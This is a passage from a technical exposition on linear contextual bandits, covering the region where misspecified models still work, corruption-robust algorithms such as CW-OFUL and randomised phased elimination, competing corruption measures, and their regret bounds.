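The abstract of the 2026 version of *Bad Values but Good Behavior* describes the robust problems as "a broad class of instances". The region they form is large in the sense that it is unbounded, but neither the theorems nor the simulations measure what share of realistic problems it contains.

Small examples give a rough idea of how often a problem falls in the region. With features 3 and 1 and two positive rewards, the problem is in the region exactly when action 1 is better. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, that happens half the time. For the three-action example, the share under the same assumption is 5/18, or about 28%. With K actions, a single positive feature and positive rewards, a problem is in the region only if the action with the largest feature is best. If the feature is unrelated to the rewards, the share is 1/K, or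 0.1% for 1,000 actions. The share is usually higher with real features.

These examples also show that LinUCB can pick the right action by luck. With rewards of 20 for action 1 and 18 for action 2, it takes action 1 because every fit with a positive weight favours that action. If the rewards were swapped, LinUCB would still take action 1 and lose 2 in every round.

The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of actions grows, because each new action adds more fits that must rank a\* first. It fails whenever another action has the same features as the best one. It also requires that any d bad actions with independent features be enough to identify the best action, so without noise a learner could try d such actions once each and then take the action with the highest predicted reward. The hidden-action problem behind the worst-case lower bound is outside the region because a fit to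 d actions with zero reward predicts zero for every action.

Nonlinear models can have much larger robust regions. Banerjee and Gopalan describe a two-action model in which the two rewards must differ by a fixed small amount, in either direction. If the learner samples both actions, the best fit ranks them correctly whenever their true rewards differ by more than that amount. But the version for K actions needs K − 1 parameters, almost one per action, so it loses the main advantage of a linear model.

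As with the gap-based conditions, a learner can sometimes refute this condition from partial data but cannot confirm it. If two sets of d well-sampled actions give fits that clearly rank different actions first, the problem is outside the region.

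## Do methods for corrupted rewards also handle misspecification?

A deviation from the linear model is a kind of corruption, so methods for corrupted rewards also apply to misspecified ones. They help most when the learner rarely takes the deviating actions. When deviations are widespread, their guarantees are no better than those of methods for misspecification, and sometimes worse by a factor of √d. They also give no protection if the best action deviates and the learner never tries it.

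### Deviations as corruption

Research on corruption assumes that rewards are linear but that an adversary changes what the learner observes, for example through fake clicks. The observed reward is

rₜ = ⟨aₜ, θ⟩ + ηₜ + cₜ,

where cₜ is the adversary's shift in round t. The corruption level is the total shift, C = Σ |cₜ|. The adversary in Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, is powerful. It knows θ, and it sees both the learner's action and the noise before it chooses the shift.

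A fixed deviation corresponds to cₜ = Δ(aₜ), so C is at most εT. C can be much smaller, because an action adds to it only when the learner takes that action. An action that deviates by 0.4 adds 400 to C if the learner takes it 1,000 times. Corruption can also describe occasional errors. If bots shift the reward by 1 during 2,000 of a million rounds, ε is 1 but C is only 2,000.

However, work on corruption usually measures regret on the linear part of the rewards. That makes sense for fake clicks, which are worth nothing to the site, but a deviation is part of the real reward. If R₀(T) is the regret on the linear part and a\* is the action with the highest true expected reward, then for a fixed action set

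R(T) ≤ R₀(T) + C + T|Δ(a\*)|.

The last term remains even if the learner never takes a\*, in which case C does not include the deviation of a\*. Bogunovic and colleagues remark that counting corruption as part of the reward changes regret by at most order C. For misspecification, this holds only if C also includes the deviation of the best action, as it does in Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*.

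In the earlier example where only the best article deviates from the linear model, an algorithm that never shows that article has C = 0 and can have low regret on the linear part, yet it loses 1/4 per round in real clicks. Showing the article a few times may not help, because a corruption-robust algorithm is designed to discount a few surprisingly high rewards, even though here they are genuine.

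### Two measures of corruption

In *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, Liu and colleagues compare C with a second measure, which adds up the largest shift that the adversary plans for any action in each round:

C = Σₜ |cₜ(aₜ)| and C∞ = Σₜ max over a of |cₜ(a)|.

Using C is equivalent to letting the adversary choose the size of the corruption after it sees the action. Using C∞ is equivalent to making it choose before. For a fixed action set, the lowest worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee is, up to logarithms,

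- d√T + dC for corruption that depends on the chosen action;
- d√T + √d C∞ for corruption fixed before the choice.

A small example shows where dC comes from. Suppose each of d actions has its own feature, and one has reward 1 while the others have reward 0. The adversary changes the good action's reward to 0 the first C times the learner takes it. After dC/2 rounds, the learner has taken fewer than half of the actions more than C times each. If the good action is equally likely to be any of them, then with probability at least 1/2 the learner has seen only zeros and has lost 1 in almost every round. An adversary that must commit in advance has to plan this change in every round, so hiding the action for dC/2 rounds requires C∞ = dC/2.

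Liu and colleagues achieve both bounds with a randomised version of phased elimination. In each phase, the learner draws every action at random from an optimal design ρ instead of taking each one a planned number of times. In a phase of m rounds, a shift of size c in one observation of action a moves the prediction for action b by

|c| · |bᵀG(ρ)⁻¹a| / m.

The middle factor is at most d for any pair of actions, but its average over random draws of a is at most √d. An adversary that sees the draw can concentrate its corruption on the most influential actions and move a prediction by about dC/m, while one that commits before the draw can move it by only about √d C∞/m. The learner raises the elimination threshold to allow for this error, so it needs C or C∞ as an input. Over m rounds, the error adds dC or √d C∞ to the regret, and this can happen in each of about log T phases.

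The second bound requires the random draws. If the algorithm is deterministic, the adversary can predict its action and corrupt only that one, so C∞ equals C and the regret is at least of order dC∞. This is consistent with the earlier result that deterministic phased elimination loses only about ε√d per round, because fixed deviations do not depend on the learner's choices.

For a fixed deviation from linearity, C∞ is εT, so √d C∞ is the familiar ε√d T. If every action the learner takes deviates by ε, then C is also εT, and the dC bound becomes εdT. At d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the dC bound allows a loss of about 1 per round, compared with 0.1 for the √d C∞ bound. The dC bound is smaller only if the average deviation of the actions taken is below ε/√d.

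Liu and colleagues also point out that the analysis of SupLinUCB, the multi-level algorithm that adapts to unknown ε, gives a bound in terms of a third measure,

C_sq = √( T Σₜ cₜ(aₜ)² ).

Its regret is of order d√T + √d C_sq, up to logarithms. C_sq, like C, depends only on the actions the learner takes. The table compares the three corruption terms for d = 100, a million rounds and deviations of 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms. The learning term d√T is 100,000 in every case.

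| Share of rounds with a deviating action | dC | √d C_sq | √d C∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 1% | 50,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.01% | 500 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

For fixed deviations, √d C_sq is at most √d C∞, and it exceeds dC only when fewer than one in d rounds involve a deviating action. In the last row, both dC and √d C_sq are small compared with the learning term. A practitioner who expects fixed deviations therefore gains little from a method designed for corruption, especially as SupLinUCB does not require C as an input. These figures all exclude the best action's deviation.

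Corruption adds the same amount to the regret when the weights θ can also change arbitrarily from round to round. Algorithms for that problem typically divide an observed reward by the probability of the action taken, so a shift in the reward of an action with probability 1% is multiplied by 100. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) limits this effect by giving each action a radius that controls how far one observation can move the estimates. It proves regret of order d√T + dC, whose first term is smaller by a factor of √d than in the earlier bound of Liu and colleagues.

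### Weighted regression

Phased elimination needs a fixed action set. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) presents CW-OFUL, a method for action sets that change. CW-OFUL is LinUCB, except that its regression gives less weight to uncertain observations.

In ordinary LinUCB, shifting the reward in round s by cₛ moves the estimate by up to |cₛ| · ‖aₛ‖, measured in the norm that defines the confidence ellipsoid. The factor ‖aₛ‖ can be close to 1 when the algorithm has little data on similar actions. To cover the worst case, the algorithm must add about C to the bonus multiplier β. The bonuses ‖aₜ‖ add up to about √(dT), so regret grows by about C√(dT), with C multiplying √(dT) instead of being added to it.

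CW-OFUL proceeds as follows in each round.

1. It computes G = λI + Σ wₛaₛaₛᵀ and the weighted estimate θ̂ = G⁻¹ Σ wₛaₛrₛ.
2. It takes the action with the highest ⟨a, θ̂⟩ + β‖a‖, where ‖a‖ now uses the weighted G.
3. It gives the new observation the weight wₜ = min(1, α/‖aₜ‖), for a fixed threshold α.

Suppose α = 0.1. An observation with ‖aₜ‖ = 0.05 gets full weight, while one with ‖aₜ‖ = 1 gets a weight of 0.1. Each shift now moves the estimate by at most

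wₛ · |cₛ| · ‖aₛ‖ ≤ α|cₛ|,

and this influence can only shrink later, because G grows. All the corruption together moves the estimate by at most αC. The adversary gains most by corrupting observations of unfamiliar actions, and those are the ones that the algorithm discounts. If the algorithm takes similar actions repeatedly, ‖a‖ falls and later observations count for more.

With α of about R√d/C, the movement αC is about R√d, which is no larger than the usual allowance for noise. The multiplier β therefore stays of order √d. Lower weights slow down learning, but only by a limited amount. Rounds with full weight contribute about √(dT) to the sum of bonuses, as usual. In every other round, wₜ‖aₜ‖ = α, so

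‖aₜ‖ = wₜ‖aₜ‖² / α.

The weighted squares wₜ‖aₜ‖² total order d log T, by the same argument as for LinUCB, so these rounds add about d/α, or √d C, to the sum. Multiplying both parts by β gives regret of order d√T + dC, up to logarithms. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) still calls this bound optimal, and studies the same problem with heavy-tailed noise.

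For misspecified rewards, the learner can set C = εT, which gives εdT. He and colleagues note that this is a factor of √d worse than the best possible. This setting prevents LinUCB's failure in the earlier two-action problem. But over a million rounds with the same parameters as before, α is 0.000004. Ignoring noise, the algorithm takes action 2, the better one, in every round, and its million observations add only as much to G as six observations at full weight. The bonus stays so large that the algorithm would take action 2 even if the rewards were linear and action 1 were slightly better.

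### Earlier methods

*Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Zhao, Zhou and Gu, 2021), which preceded CW-OFUL, divides the data among about log₂ T levels. In each round, the algorithm selects level ℓ with probability of about 2^(−ℓ) and uses the reward to update only that level's estimate. If the adversary must choose the corruption before the level is selected, level ℓ receives only about a 2^(−ℓ) share of the total corruption C. A level with 2^ℓ close to C therefore receives a total corruption of about 1, however the adversary spreads it over the rounds.

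Each level also uses an estimate based on all the data, with an allowance for corruption that grows with ℓ. It considers only weight vectors that fit both estimates. If no vector fits both, it uses the set from the next, more cautious level. The algorithm does not require C as an input, but the levels that are safe from corruption get few rounds, so their estimates improve slowly. The regret bound is about C²d√T, which is sublinear only if C grows more slowly than T^(1/4), or about 32 for a million rounds.

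Bogunovic and colleagues instead use phased elimination with a higher threshold. Their algorithm takes every action in the design a minimum number of times, so that one corrupted reward has little effect on an action's average. If C is known, regret is of order √(dT log K) + d^(3/2) C, up to logarithmic factors. The corruption term is additive, but larger than that of weighted regression by a factor of √d.

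They tested a version that does not know C on simulated problems with 50 actions, five features, 40,000 rounds and C = 150. One attack reversed the sign of the expected reward whenever it acted. Average final regret was similar for robust elimination, LinUCB and Thompson sampling. In the worst two of ten runs, however, regret kept growing linearly for LinUCB and Thompson sampling but levelled off for robust elimination. The attacks stop once the budget is spent, so these results provide little evidence about deviations that last for the whole run.

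### When C is unknown

A learner that doesn't know C can run CW-OFUL as if C were √T. If the true C is at most √T, regret is of order d√T, up to logarithms. Otherwise, it can be linear in T. If the reward of every action taken deviates from linearity by ε, the condition C ≤ √T requires ε ≤ 1/√T, or 0.001 for a million rounds.

No algorithm can do much better against an adversary that sees its actions. Suppose an algorithm has regret of at most R without corruption, and one of two actions is worse by 1/2. The algorithm takes that action at most 2R times. If the action is instead better by 1/2, an adversary can lower its reward by 1 each time it is taken, for a total corruption of at most 2R. The algorithm then receives the same rewards as in the first case, so it loses 1/2 in nearly every round. Bogunovic and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind for two features, and He and colleagues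 extend it to d features, where corruption of order R/d is enough.

Corruption is easier to handle when it is fixed before the learner chooses an action. The model selection method of Wei and colleagues turns an algorithm that needs C∞ as an input into one that does not, and multiplies the regret bound by only about log T. Liu and colleagues apply this method to their randomised elimination algorithm. For changing action sets, He and colleagues combine it with CW-OFUL to get a regret bound of d√T + dC∞. For action sets that are independent or follow a Markov chain, the reduction in *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* gives a bound of d√T + d^(3/2) C∞.

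### From corruption to errors proportional to the gap

Under gap-adjusted misspecification, where each action's deviation is at most ρ times its suboptimality gap, low regret implies low corruption. Liu and colleagues use this to show that any algorithm robust to the corruption level C also handles this kind of misspecification.

The learner chooses a corruption limit C′ in advance. Suppose that after every round t, the algorithm guarantees regret of at most A√t + BC′ on the linear part of the rewards, provided that the corruption so far is at most C′. The argument below omits the allowance for random fluctuations.

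1. **Bound the corruption by the regret.** No action taken deviates by more than ρ times its gap, so the total corruption after t rounds is at most ρR(t).
2. **Convert the regret.** The best action has no deviation, so R(t) ≤ R₀(t) + ρR(t). Therefore R(t) ≤ R₀(t)/(1 − ρ).
3. **Choose the allowance.** Set C′ so that C′ = ρ(A√T + BC′)/(1 − ρ) + 1. This has a positive solution if ρB is less than 1 − ρ.
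4. **Show that the corruption stays within it.** Suppose the corruption first exceeds C′ in round t. The guarantee still held in the round before, so the regret up to then was at most (A√T + BC′)/(1 − ρ). By step 1, the corruption was at most C′ − 1. One more round adds at most 1, so the corruption cannot exceed C′ after all.
5. **Apply the guarantee to the whole run.** Regret is at most (A√T + BC′)/(1 − ρ), and C′ is itself of order √T.

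Step 4 is needed because the guarantee assumes low corruption, but the amount of corruption depends on the regret being bounded. If ρ is at most 1/2 and at most 1/(4B), Liu and colleagues obtain a regret bound of 6A√T plus a term of order √T. The learner has to know A and B but not ρ, since it can calculate C′ using the largest ρ allowed.

For the best corruption-robust algorithms, B is of order d log T, so ρ can be at most of order 1/(d log T). With d = 10 and a million rounds, 1/(4d log T) is about 0.0018, even before including the constant in B. Under the specialised analysis of phased elimination, ρ can be as large as 0.020, about eleven times as much.

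The reduction works with many algorithms. It doesn't require a fixed action set, so it also applies to CW-OFUL with changing action sets, if the best action in every round fits the linear model exactly. Liu and colleagues extend it to problems with H decisions in sequence, where the model of what happens next can also be wrong. There, the total error that a strategy encounters must be at most ρ times the reward it loses compared with the best strategy. With ρ up to order 1/(dH), ignoring logarithms, regret over T repetitions is of order √(d³H²T).
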